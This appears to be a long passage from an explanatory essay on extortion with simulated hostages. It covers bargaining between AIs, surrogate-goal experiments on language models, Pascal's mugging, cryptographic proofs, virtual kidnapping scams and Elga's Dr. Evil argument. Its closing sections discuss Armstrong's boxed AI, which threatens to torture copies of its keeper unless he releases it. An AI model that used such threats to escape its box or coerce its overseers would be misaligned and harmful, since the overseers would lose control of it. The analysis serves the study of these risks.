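The asymmetry holds even without a common unit for comparing the two AIs' losses, because each AI can compare its own loss from giving in with its own loss from refusing. If a humane AI minds every extra victim equally, a threatener can make refusal arbitrarily bad for that AI by adding more victims. A paperclip maximiser can lose at most the paperclips it has or expects to make. Threatening those might still be enough to extort it, but only for an opponent who can reach them.

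The argument for escaping these threats by ceasing to care about simulated people applies equally to anything a threatener can harm, including one's children. Ceasing to care may not even stop the threats. A threatener that needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting what it demands will threaten even someone who claims not to care, since the claim might be false.

### When both sides are AI systems

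Suppose a humane AI and a paperclip maximiser each control half of a region of space, and the maximiser threatens to run a billion suffering minds unless the humane AI gives up a tenth of its territory. Running those minds would take some computing power that the maximiser could have used to plan factories. The humane AI may consider their suffering worse than losing the territory.

But even an agent with no feelings needs energy, raw materials and working computers to pursue almost any goal, so the maximiser also has things to lose. The humane AI can threaten its factories, which gives the maximiser a reason not to carry out the first threat, just as Bob's button gives Alice one. The humane AI can also promise to make some paperclips if the maximiser leaves it alone, which gives the maximiser something to lose by turning hostile. So the maximiser's advantage is greatest when it is out of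 reach or wants nothing that the other side can offer. When the two are about equally strong and within range of each other, the possibility of retaliation may matter more than the difference in what they care about.

Retaliation can start a fight that leaves both AIs and the hostages worse off. It also harms the humane AI, so the maximiser may doubt that the humane AI would retaliate. AI systems may be able to remove such doubts better than people can, by binding themselves to act automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such commitments may be believable only if no human can stop them, which would give people a reason to hand these decisions to machines.

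In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that a superintelligence might threaten to mistreat simulated minds, or promise to reward them, "in order to blackmail or incentivize various external agents". This motive appears in a passage on mind crime whose main example is about research rather than leverage. In that example, an AI creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, experiments on them and destroys them when they are no longer informative, much as scientists kill laboratory rats. There could be far more victims than in any genocide in history.

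The AI's reasons matter for preventing the harm, though they make no difference to the victims. An AI makes hostages only because somebody objects to their suffering, so an AI built solely to minimise suffering could give its rivals a reason to cause some. Some writers on AI safety suggest giving a powerful AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goals turn out badly. Using reducing suffering as that goal might attract this kind of threat if there are several powerful AIs, even though it sounds safe.

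Giving in to a threat doesn't always spare the hostages, because the threatener may hurt some of them in advance to show that it is serious. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists partly carrying out a threat as one way to demonstrate commitment.

### Giving the threatener something else to aim at

Baumann has also proposed a way to reduce the harm when threats do occur. The owner of an AI agent gives it a surrogate goal, an added concern about something harmless that threateners can target instead. Suppose a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob could make his agent mind just as much if the rival burned $100. The rival could then threaten to burn its own money with the same chance of getting its way, but if the agent refused and the rival carried out the threat, Bob would be unharmed. Similarly, the humane AI could be made to mind someone wasting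 a given amount of computation as much as it minds them using it to torture simulated hostages.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this on language models that are now several generations old. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea to the model in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked well, and so did a three-step procedure. One copy of the model checks whether someone is threatening to burn money, another rewrites this as an ordinary threat, and a third, which has seen nothing about surrogate goals, decides what to do.

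The separation matters because a model that knows it is facing the harmless version may refuse on the grounds that nobody will get hurt, which would give the rival good reason to go back to the harmful one. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making threats, it changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

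Surrogate goals don't make extortion less profitable, and they work only if the threatener believes the agent has them. In the version Oesterheld and colleagues tested, the threatener also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both threats cost it the same and succeed equally often. To give it one, they suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat. Even this small difference might be enough to sway a threatener that holds simulated hostages, because it wants the payment and gains nothing from the suffering itself.

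### Do more hostages mean more leverage?

A million hostages won't be a million times as persuasive as one to every target. Some targets, for example, think that exact duplicates count only once. Even if the target cares about each hostage equally, hurting real hostages costs money, so the threatener needs a higher chance of payment as it adds more of them. Suppose the demand is still $1,000 and each hostage costs $3 to hurt. To break even, the threatener needs a 0.3% chance of payment with one hostage, 23% with 100, and 75% with 1,000. With a million, it would be risking $3 million for $1,000.

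*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes the same trade-off. A bigger threat makes refusal look worse to the target but costs more to carry out, so Baumann doesn't expect threateners to always make the largest threat they can. In this example, the threatener does best to stop adding hostages when one more would add more to the expected cost of carrying out the threat than to the expected payment. If one hostage is enough to make the target pay, the money spent on the other 999,999 is wasted.

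Claiming to have hostages requires no resources, however many one claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 thought experiment, Pascal's mugging, is an extreme case. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill so many people that the number has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but someone who multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability still seems to have to pay. Even with far fewer victims, say 10¹⁰⁰, and each life valued at $10 million, refusing is the worse bet if the probability that he is telling the truth is above 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁷. It is hard to justify being that sure of anything, and if the target is, the stranger can name a bigger number. He can also come back tomorrow, and anyone who pays for this reason will keep paying until they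 have nothing left.

In 2009 Bostrom published a version as a dialogue, in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to return twice its value the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger points out that a return of 2,000 times the money would be a good bet even if there were only one chance in a thousand that he would keep his word. Pascal thinks the chance is smaller still, so the mugger raises the offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

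One response, called bounded utility, is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, so that the stranger can't keep raising the stakes. If the worst possible outcome counts as no more than a quadrillion times as bad as losing five dollars, the target can refuse whenever the threat is less likely than one in a quadrillion. The drawback is that extra victims hardly matter close to the limit, so an agent reasoning this way could be almost indifferent between a huge number of people suffering and twice as many. Many people find that hard to accept, particularly if they believe that every simulated person counts.

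Another answer is that the stranger's story becomes less believable as he claims more victims. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason in reply to Yudkowsky's original post. If one person's decision settles the fate of N others, very few people can be in a position to make such a decision, and the chance of being one of them should be roughly one in N. The probability therefore falls as fast as the stakes rise, and the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who followed this rule would have to reject any theory on which they could affect vast numbers of people, even when the evidence looked overwhelming.

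The bluntest answer is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. People do this all the time, and it lets them dismiss the stranger. But it is hard to say where the cut-off should be, and the results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone ignores every risk below one in a million. They would still worry about a chemical plant with a one in 500,000 chance of poisoning the town. But if the danger comes from ten valves, each with a one in five million chance of poisoning the town, they could ignore each valve in turn and so ignore the whole risk.

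Bostrom has argued that a superintelligent AI with a flawed decision theory could be disastrous for this kind of reason. If a humane AI multiplied stakes by probabilities, however large the stakes or small the probabilities, its opponents could get whatever they wanted from it by describing hostages they didn't have.

A threatener with a real computer is a harder case, because all three answers rely on the absurdity of the street mugger's story. They offer much less protection against a threat of moderate size that might well be true. The hardware does limit the number of hostages. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could run about 100,000 copies at normal speed if each needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and about 1,000 if each needs 10¹⁷, so the target can dismiss any claim that it is running trillions of people. But if the owner claims to be running 100,000, and the target gives this a 1% chance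 of being true, the expected number of victims is 1,000, and neither the claimed number nor the probability is extreme enough to dismiss.

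## Proving that the hostages exist

A target who thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is running 100,000 hostages needs some basis for that 1%, and a message on a screen provides very little. For payment to do any good, five things have to be true:

1. The threatener is running a program, or can run one.
2. The program is a person who can suffer.
3. It is the person the threatener claims it is.
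4. The threatener will hurt that person if the target refuses.
5. The threatener will spare that person if the target pays.

If the target gives each of these five claims a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. A target who would give in to spare anyone at all can ignore the question of identity, but not the other four claims.

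### Showing that a program ran

A target who checked the claim by repeating the computation would be running the hostage again, and so torturing it too. Cryptographers can avoid this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party show that a stated program produced a stated result while keeping chosen details secret. Anyone can check the proof without running the program. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews such proofs for AI services, whose customers can't otherwise tell whether a company ran the model it advertised.

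The prover first publishes a short fingerprint of the program, so it can't swap in a different one later. It then turns every step of the computation into equations and must show that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Many of the claims it has to prove have the form "this long list of numbers adds up to v". A method called sumcheck tests such a claim in rounds. In each round, the checker picks a random number, the prover answers with a simple formula, and the list halves in length, so a list of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so a random number from a huge range will almost certainly expose a false one.

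Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving a 13-billion-parameter language model has read one text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from new examples, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds but checks only the neurons along a path through the network. Full proofs may also be getting faster. The company Attestable reports a speed for a 31-billion-parameter model that works out to about 20 times faster per token than the 15-minute figure.

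Nobody has made such a proof for a brain emulation. If proving an emulation also took a thousand times as much work as running it, an hour of a copy's life that costs $3 to run would cost $3,000 to prove. A threatener demanding $1,000 would then lose money even if the target was certain to pay. It could save money by proving only samples. It would fingerprint a record of the whole hour, and the target would then pick 50 seconds at random for it to prove, which would cost about $42. If the threatener had faked a tenth of the hour, the target would have a 99.5% chance of catching it.

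A proof that the copy ran in the past doesn't show that it still exists. Kidnappers used to solve this problem by photographing the hostage with that day's newspaper. Similarly, the target can make up a random sentence for the threatener to show the copy, and ask for a proof that covers the copy's reply. Such a proof would show that the copy was running after the target sent the sentence.

But no proof of this kind can show how many identical copies were run. The same calculation always produces the same numbers, so a threatener that ran the program once could pass off its proof as evidence of a million runs. Armstrong's boxed AI relies on having a great many copies of its keeper in the same conversation, and it could not prove how many there were.

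### Whether it is a person, and which one

A proof that a program ran doesn't help establish whether the program is conscious. It shows that some arithmetic is correct, which people don't dispute when they disagree about whether a simulated brain can feel pain. The proof also doesn't show what kind of hardware ran the program, and according to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the hardware.

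If the threatener keeps the program secret, the target can't tell what sort of program it is. The program's fingerprint doesn't help, because a chatbot instructed to beg for mercy would have one too. The threatener could let experts check whether the program has the structure of a scanned brain, but would risk giving away a file that may have cost $100 billion to make.

The target can test who the copy is by asking it about private memories. If it is supposed to be her dead father, she might ask what he whispered to her at her wedding. An imitation built from his letters would have to guess. Suppose she initially gives the copy a one in a million chance of being real, and asks a question with 1,000 equally likely answers. A right answer raises the chance to about one in a thousand, and a second right answer to a similar question raises it to about one in two.

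This calculation assumes that an impostor can only guess, but the threatener might have found the answers in old emails or overheard them. The test works best when the hostage is supposed to be a copy of the target herself, because she can ask about something she has never said aloud or written down. Even then, a right answer shows only that the threatener has her memories in some form, and it might have extracted them from a scan without running a copy of her.

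### Fakes are cheaper than hostages

Low costs make simulated hostages a more practical threat but a less believable one, because pretending to have hostages costs even less. The threatener in the earlier example, who sent demands to 10,000 people, spent $9,900 on tormenting copies. A bluffer who sent the same demands would save that money, as well as the cost of making the copies, which could be far higher.

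The target learns very little from a bare threat, because people without hostages can send the same message as people with them. Suppose one such message in a thousand is genuine, and the target would give up $10,000 to spare a copy an hour of agony. Paying is then worth at most $10 to her, even if she trusts the threatener to keep its word.

Threateners who have hostages need to do something that bluffers can't easily imitate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the related point that everyone has a reason to look determined, whatever they intend. Baumann concludes that a rational agent should therefore respond only to how strong a signal is.

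### Virtual kidnapping

Criminals already collect ransoms for hostages they don't have. In a virtual kidnapping, a caller claims to be holding a relative who is actually safe. The FBI says the trick is at least two decades old, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026), but AI has made it more convincing. The article also cites a Tennessee Bureau of Investigation warning that callers can make a relative's saved number appear on the victim's phone.

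In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) reports that a man told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, that a drug cartel had her daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she finally called her daughter, she learned that the daughter had been at work all along. In tests by the security company McAfee, three seconds of recorded speech were enough to make a clone with an 85% match to the speaker's voice.

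The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* warned in December 2025 that other criminals alter photos from social media to look like evidence that they are holding someone. The fakes often contain mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo, so some criminals send them in messages that soon disappear. In Action News Jax's *Fake photos, real fear*, an FBI agent said the picture doesn't have to be perfect, because frightened families under pressure are easier to convince.

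The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first in the series to count losses from AI-related scams. It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025. Scams that used cloned voices of loved ones in distress accounted for just over $5 million, or less than 1% of those losses. AI came up in 1,764 of the 89,129 extortion complaints. These figures are probably too low, since many victims never report the crime or don't realise that the criminals used AI, but fake hostages still seem to be a small part of AI-related crime.

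Fakes also make it harder for real kidnappers to prove that they have a hostage. After Nancy Guthrie, the mother of the television host Savannah Guthrie, was kidnapped in Arizona, her children told the supposed kidnappers in a video that proof-of-life images are now easy to fake and asked for undisputed proof that she was alive, according to BGR's *The FBI Says This Terrifying Photo Scam Could Target Anyone*. Someone who really was holding a simulated hostage would have the same problem, and a film of the copy in pain would prove little because it could also be faked.

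The usual checks for a virtual kidnapping work differently when the claimed hostage is a simulated copy. The FBI advises people to contact their relative before considering payment, and to agree on a code word in advance. A phone call exposes a virtual kidnapping because the threat depends on the relative being missing, but the original of a copied person will answer whether or not the copy exists. A code word exposes a criminal who has only cloned the relative's voice, but a faithful copy would know it.

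Del Mastro found out the same day that the threat was false, but the target of a simulated kidnapping might never find out. Nobody can yet copy a human being, though, so anyone who claims to be torturing a copy today is bluffing. Del Mastro could not rule out the threat in this way, because real kidnappers exist.

### Would the threatener go through with it?

Suppose the target is convinced the copy is real but refuses to pay. Hurting the copy would cost the threatener $3 and bring in no money. When Alice presses her button, other people can see that Bob is ruined and may fear her next threat. But they can't see what happens to a copy, so the threatener could save the $3 and claim to have hurt it. The threatener would have to prove the punishment to gain a reputation from it, which would cost more. Still, $3 is so little that the threatener might hurt the copy out of spite.

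Hurting some copies in advance might show resolve, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that this doesn't work if the threatener can carry out the threat only in the distant future. A boxed AI that plans to scan its keeper's brain after escaping has no copies to hurt yet. Even if the threatener already has copies, it would be hurting them while it still hopes the target will give in. That is weaker evidence of what it would do after the target had refused and it had nothing left to gain.

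The threatener might instead show the target its code, including the instruction to punish a refusal. The target would have to be sure that the code contained no hidden exception. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem in connection with "treaty bots", AI systems that rivals might build to enforce an agreement. They suggest that if one side can't detect tricks hidden in the code, it should write the bot and let the more capable side inspect it. A superintelligent extortionist would reverse this by asking a less capable target to inspect its code. The threatener could also change the code after showing it. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't rule this out, because it covers a calculation that has already happened, and the punishment is still to come.

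Complete openness on both sides wouldn't necessarily help the threatener either. If two agents can read each other's code, the threatener may see that the target will refuse and drop the threat, but the target may just as well see that the threatener will punish her and comply. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution. It also mentions an argument that an AI could be at a disadvantage if it can predict people perfectly but they can't understand it. A person who binds herself to refuse knows that the AI will notice, while the AI can't show her that it has bound itself to punish her.

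### Why would the target look?

In the 2010 discussion of Armstrong's boxed AI, one participant asked why a target would check a threatener's commitment. If Bob never finds out that Alice has wired her button to a timer, the wiring can't influence him and she gains nothing by installing it. Checking only makes him easier to extort.

Someone replied that the AI might already have bound itself to carry out the threat against anyone who refuses to inspect its code. The original questioner asked how the target would come to believe that. The target can't learn of the commitment from the code without looking, and the commitment gives her no reason to look unless she already believes it exists.

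A threatener can get around a refusal to look if the target doesn't have to do anything to receive the evidence. Bob can't help seeing a timer on the table in front of him. He might also hear that Alice has punished other people who wouldn't look. Evidence for a simulated hostage is much easier to avoid, because someone has to read code, question the copy and check proofs. Another participant proposed running away from anyone who offered such evidence.

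Refusing to look also has drawbacks. A target who cares about the copies may want to know whether they exist. And if the threatener committed to carrying out the threat before it made the demand, her ignorance won't protect the copies.

### Paying for a release nobody can check

A threatener that deletes the copy in front of witnesses after the target pays may still have another. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that a server can't prove it has kept no secret backup, because copying ordinary data is undetectable. At one byte per synapse, a human emulation would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or 4 to 34 hard disks of 30 terabytes each.

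There is an exception if the target knows exactly how much memory the threatener has. She can send enough random data to fill all of it, then ask for the data back. If the machine returns everything, it had no room to keep the copy. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) calls this a limited form of deletion because it depends on a known limit to the other side's memory. The test fails if the threatener has a disk that the target doesn't know about.

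Quantum physics offers another way to prove deletion, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use this to encrypt ordinary data in quantum form, so that whoever holds it can prove they can no longer read it, even if they later get the key. Researchers are still trying to make such schemes more efficient, as in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026).

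None of this helps once a threatener has the copy in ordinary form, because the data's owner has to encode it before handing it over. An extortionist who scanned someone's brain had the unprotected file from the start. The technique might still prevent some kidnappings. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* describes a quantum server that can compute on encrypted data and later prove that it has deleted the data. If such a server could do this for something as large as an emulation, people could run their emulations on rented computers without giving the hardware's owner a hostage.

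Since the threatener can keep the file, it can demand another ransom after being paid. If there is a 90% chance after each payment that it will repeat the demand, and the target always pays, a $1,000 ransom will cost her $10,000 on average. A ransomware gang has some reason to keep its word, because its victims can see whether their files unlock and tell others. Someone who pays for a copy's release can't see whether it happens, so a threatener can't easily build a reputation for releasing hostages.

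The value of paying depends on how much it reduces the risk of harm. Suppose the target thinks there is a 30% chance that the threatener will hurt the copy if she refuses, and a 20% chance that it will do so even if she pays. If preventing the harm is worth $10,000 to her, paying is worth $1,000. If paying does not change the risk, it is worth nothing to her, even if she is certain that the copy exists and can suffer.

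A boxed AI's keeper is in a better position than most targets, because the keeper may be able to delete any copies by wiping the whole machine. If the keeper lets the AI out, as it asks, nobody can be sure of deleting the copies.

### Inspecting what computers run

Even if nobody pays, other people may want to find and free the hostages. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds without anyone noticing. They suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. Rules against mind crime might even have to cover harm entirely within an AI's private thoughts. They conclude that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run such minds, including privately owned computers.

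A full search of a computer would be an extraordinary invasion of privacy if human officials did it. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector with full access to the computer, which would report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of everything else. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. The computer's owner would also need to know that the inspector was running the published code, which a zero-knowledge proof might help show.

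Finding the hostages might be harder than examining them. Saad's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) lists making threats credible as one reason someone might run simulations full of suffering people, and adds that such simulations could be hidden in a small space or on computers that outsiders can't inspect. The space required depends on how much computation a copy needs, which is uncertain. If one copy needs 10²¹ operations a second, it takes a million H100 chips. These draw about 700 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces, which inspectors could hardly miss. If 10¹⁵ is enough, a single chip can run a copy, and inspectors would have to keep track of every such chip in the world. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. An inspector might not be able to tell whether an encrypted computation is a tortured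 copy or a weather forecast.

The inspector would also need a way to recognise a mind that can suffer, and there is no agreed test for that. The inspector would miss hostages if the test were too strict, and mistake programs that cannot suffer for hostages if it were too loose.

If inspectors could examine every computer and disk, they could also confirm that a threatener had deleted its last copy, which no target can do alone. But their reports could help extortionists, because a trustworthy statement that a computer holds 1,000 suffering people is the evidence a threatener needs to be believed. This matters mainly when the computer is beyond the authorities' reach, since otherwise they could seize it at once.

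## Threats to someone who cannot tell whether they are the copy

A target who does not care about copies can ignore threats to any number of them, even copies that inspectors have counted. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, describes a threat that might still influence such a person.

Dr. Evil is safe from attack in a battlestation on the moon, and he is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, so Dup is reading the message too. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies, so unlike a real target, he doesn't have to wonder whether the message is true.

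Dr. Evil doesn't care about Dup's pain. But whoever reads the message can't tell from anything he sees or remembers whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because both remember the same childhood. If he is Dup and refuses to surrender, he will be the one in pain. Elga concludes that he should surrender.

Once Dr. Evil learns that a laboratory on Earth has made a copy of him, he can no longer be sure who he is, even though he knew before the message came. He can't settle the question from his memories, because the copy would have the same ones. Elga compares him with O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first time. When he wakes, he remembers no earlier waking, but that doesn't show that it is 1:00, because he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either.

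### Why fifty-fifty?

Someone can be unsure whether he is the original or the copy and still think one is much more likely. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give the two possibilities equal credence, or degree of belief.

Elga states the rule using centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, so it describes a complete situation someone could be in. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres can't tell their situations apart. The rule, which Elga calls Indifference, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence.

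The principle applies once someone believes that brains in vats exist and that their experiences match his own. It doesn't imply that everyone should be half convinced of being a brain in a vat, because it compares only people in the same possible world. Elga borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and sees from a label that they are being fed the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. This gives him a reason to wonder whether he is one of them.

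The argument for the principle starts with a case in which researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps. In the morning, he and the duplicate wake in identical rooms. Al knew the plan in advance, but when he wakes he can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate.

Elga then adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and make the duplicate whatever the result, so the coin can't affect how likely Al should think it is that he is Al. If *a* is his credence that he is Al, he should divide his belief among four possibilities like this:

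| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.1*a* | 0.1(1 − *a*) |
| Tails | 0.9*a* | 0.9(1 − *a*) |

In the last version, the researchers let only one of them wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma. If it lands tails, the duplicate wakes and Al stays in the coma. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This leaves the top left and bottom right of the table, so his credence in heads should be

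0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

Elga argues that this must equal 10%. Al knew the odds before he went to sleep, and he knew that someone would wake up feeling just like this however the coin landed. Waking therefore gives him no evidence about the coin. Setting the formula equal to 0.1 gives *a* = ½.

Elga also considers the view that Al should trust his memories and conclude that he is Al. On this view, he would wake up relieved and sure that the coin had landed heads. He could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would be sure it had landed heads, even though the coin lands tails nine times in ten.

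### Is the argument circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo object in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) that Elga assumes what he wants to prove. Suppose Al starts 90% confident that he is Al. By the same formula, when he wakes in the coma case, his credence in heads should be 50%, and if he starts at 99%, it should be about 92%. It stays at 10% only if he starts at exactly 50%. They argue that waking does give Al evidence about the coin, because the result is now tied to who he is.

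Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that he could take the 10% as a premise, provided people found it plausible without already believing in Indifference. They agreed that this would avoid the circularity, but they do not find the premise independently plausible. They still think Indifference is a reasonable default when someone has no reason to favour either answer, and they accept Elga's verdict on Dr. Evil.

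*Against Self-Location* (2024) raises a different objection to the same step. When both people are awake, Al knows everything about the world except which of them he is. In the coma case, working out which one he is also means working out how a coin landed, which is an ordinary fact about the world. The paper argues that a probability from one case needn't carry over to the other. It accepts that equal credence may describe how people naturally think, but cautions against drawing serious scientific conclusions from it.

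So Elga's proof probably fails, at least as a way of persuading someone who doesn't already lean towards his view, but his conclusion has other support. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) derives equal credence in a Dr. Evil case from the idea that events elsewhere shouldn't change the odds of being one duplicate or the other. There is also an argument from betting. If researchers duplicated 1,000 people and all 2,000 who woke bet on being the original, half would lose. Someone deciding whether to bet doesn't know that he is an original, so he can't rely on an opponent's objection that every original won.

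### Ignorance that has no number

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks it is a mistake to assign any definite probability to Dr. Evil being the copy. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability. Nobody has that kind of reason to assign a definite probability to a nuclear attack this century. Weatherson calls the first case risk and the second uncertainty, and classes not knowing who one is as uncertainty.

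Weatherson gives an example in which learning something turns risk into uncertainty. Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane, who knows nothing about the horses, thinks there is a one in six chance that he rolled a two. Then she hears him celebrating a win. She now knows that he rolled a two only if horse two won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Weatherson thinks the same thing happens with Al's coin once its result is tied to who Al is.

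Weatherson would replace the single probability with a range. Dr. Evil might put his chance of being Dup anywhere from 20% to 80%, and his chance of being Dr. Evil in the same range, which treats the two possibilities alike without calling them equally likely. Let S be how bad surrender would be for Dr. Evil and D how bad the torture would be for Dup. Surrendering is better at every probability in the range if D is more than four times S, and refusing is better at every probability in the range if D is less than a quarter of S. In between, the range doesn't settle what he should do. A sufficiently horrible threat can therefore still make surrender the better choice, despite Weatherson's objection, unless the range extends down to zero, which he allows in some cases.

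He also argues that Indifference leads to paradox when there are infinitely many duplicates. Suppose each has a serial number that she can't see. If all the numbers are equally likely, each must have probability zero, since any larger probability would add up to more than 100%. Yet every duplicate is certain to have some number. Now suppose the duplicates are immortal and lose their memories every fifty years. One of them, Morgan, has her serial number written on her left leg and her count of memory wipes on her right. If she learned that the left number was 57, she would be certain that the right one was larger, because only 58 of the infinitely many possible values (0 to 57) are not larger than 57. If she looked at the right leg first, she would instead be certain that the left number was larger.

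A threatener with finite hardware could not do this, but Weatherson has a version in which the infinity is only a possibility. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates and rolls once for the pair. He keeps doubling the number of new duplicates each round until he rolls a six and tortures that round's group. Each Odysseus faces a one in six chance from the die. But if the process ends with one Odysseus, he is tortured. If it ends with three, two are tortured, and if it ends with seven, four are. Counting this way, the chance of being tortured is always above one half. Weatherson admits that such cases don't refute Indifference, though he thinks they count against it.

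Some philosophers deny that Dr. Evil and Dup have the same evidence. On Timothy Williamson's theory, a person's evidence includes what he knows. If the real Dr. Evil knows he is on the moon, his evidence rules out that he is Dup, however similar their experiences are. This gives Dr. Evil a reason to refuse the demand, but Dup would think the same argument applied to him, and he would suffer if he acted on it.

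### How many copies it takes

Suppose Dr. Evil accepts Elga's principle and the Force has made *n* copies of him. He should think that he is the original with probability 1/(*n* + 1) and a copy with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). If he is a copy, refusing costs him D and surrendering costs nothing. If he is the original, surrendering costs him S and refusing costs nothing. A selfish Dr. Evil therefore surrenders when

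*n*D > S.

If an hour of torture is as bad for him as losing $10,000, and surrender would cost the original $1 million, he gives in once there are more than 100 copies.

Real targets would doubt the message, and the effect of that doubt depends on an unsettled question about how to count the copies. Suppose a target thinks there is a 1% chance that the copies exist. If she first estimates whether there are any copies, and only then which person she is, her chance of being a copy can't exceed 1%, even if the threatener claims to have made a trillion. She would then give in only if the torture is at least 99 times as bad as surrendering.

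She might instead weight each person who could be reading the message by how likely that person is to exist. If there is a 1% chance that a million copies exist, she should then be 99.99% sure that she is one of them. This lets the threatener overcome any fixed amount of doubt by claiming more copies, like the stranger in Pascal's mugging.

The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. Some say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half. Elga says one third, because only one of the three possible wakings goes with heads. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) also arrives at one third, though it describes as somewhat unsettling the fact that Elga's principle favours situations with many duplicates.

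Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion for a related reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. If he has *m* brains, he surrenders only when *n*D > S + *m*D, so the fate of the Earth might depend on which side had made more brains.

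### The keeper's choice

Armstrong's boxed AI puts its keeper in much the same position as Dr. Evil. In Armstrong's own version, posted on LessWrong in 2010, the AI hasn't made the copies yet. It tells the keeper, Dave, that if he refuses to release it, it will create several million copies of him as he was five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture for a thousand subjective years any copy that also refuses. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

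The AI threatens Dave before it has made any copies. If he is the sort of person who would immediately cut the power, the AI will never get to make them, so whoever hears the threat must be the real Dave. The AI can avoid this problem by starting the copies before it speaks, as it does in the retelling.

If the copies are running and Dave believes the AI, the formula seems to favor opening the box. If he is selfish, a thousand years of torture may well be worse for him than anything a free AI would do to him, and in that case a single copy would be enough to make him open it. If he is unselfish, S includes the harm that the AI might do to everyone else. But four million copies suffering for a thousand years each adds up to four billion years of torture, or about six months for every person now alive.

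Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he would always reset an AI that made this threat, so an AI that knew him well enough to copy him would know not to bother. But the AI may have to put a copy of him through the conversation to find out how he would answer. Someone who hears the threat and is sure he would refuse may therefore be the copy being tested, though the AI would still gain nothing by torturing him afterwards.

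Several other readers pointed out that a copy can't open the box. If Dave is a copy, his answer makes no difference to the outside world, and if he is the original, the AI can't torture him. So, they argued, he should decide as though he were the original and refuse. This overlooks what his answer does to him if he is a copy:

| | Releases the AI | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Dave is the original | loses S | loses nothing |
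| Dave is a copy | loses nothing | loses D |

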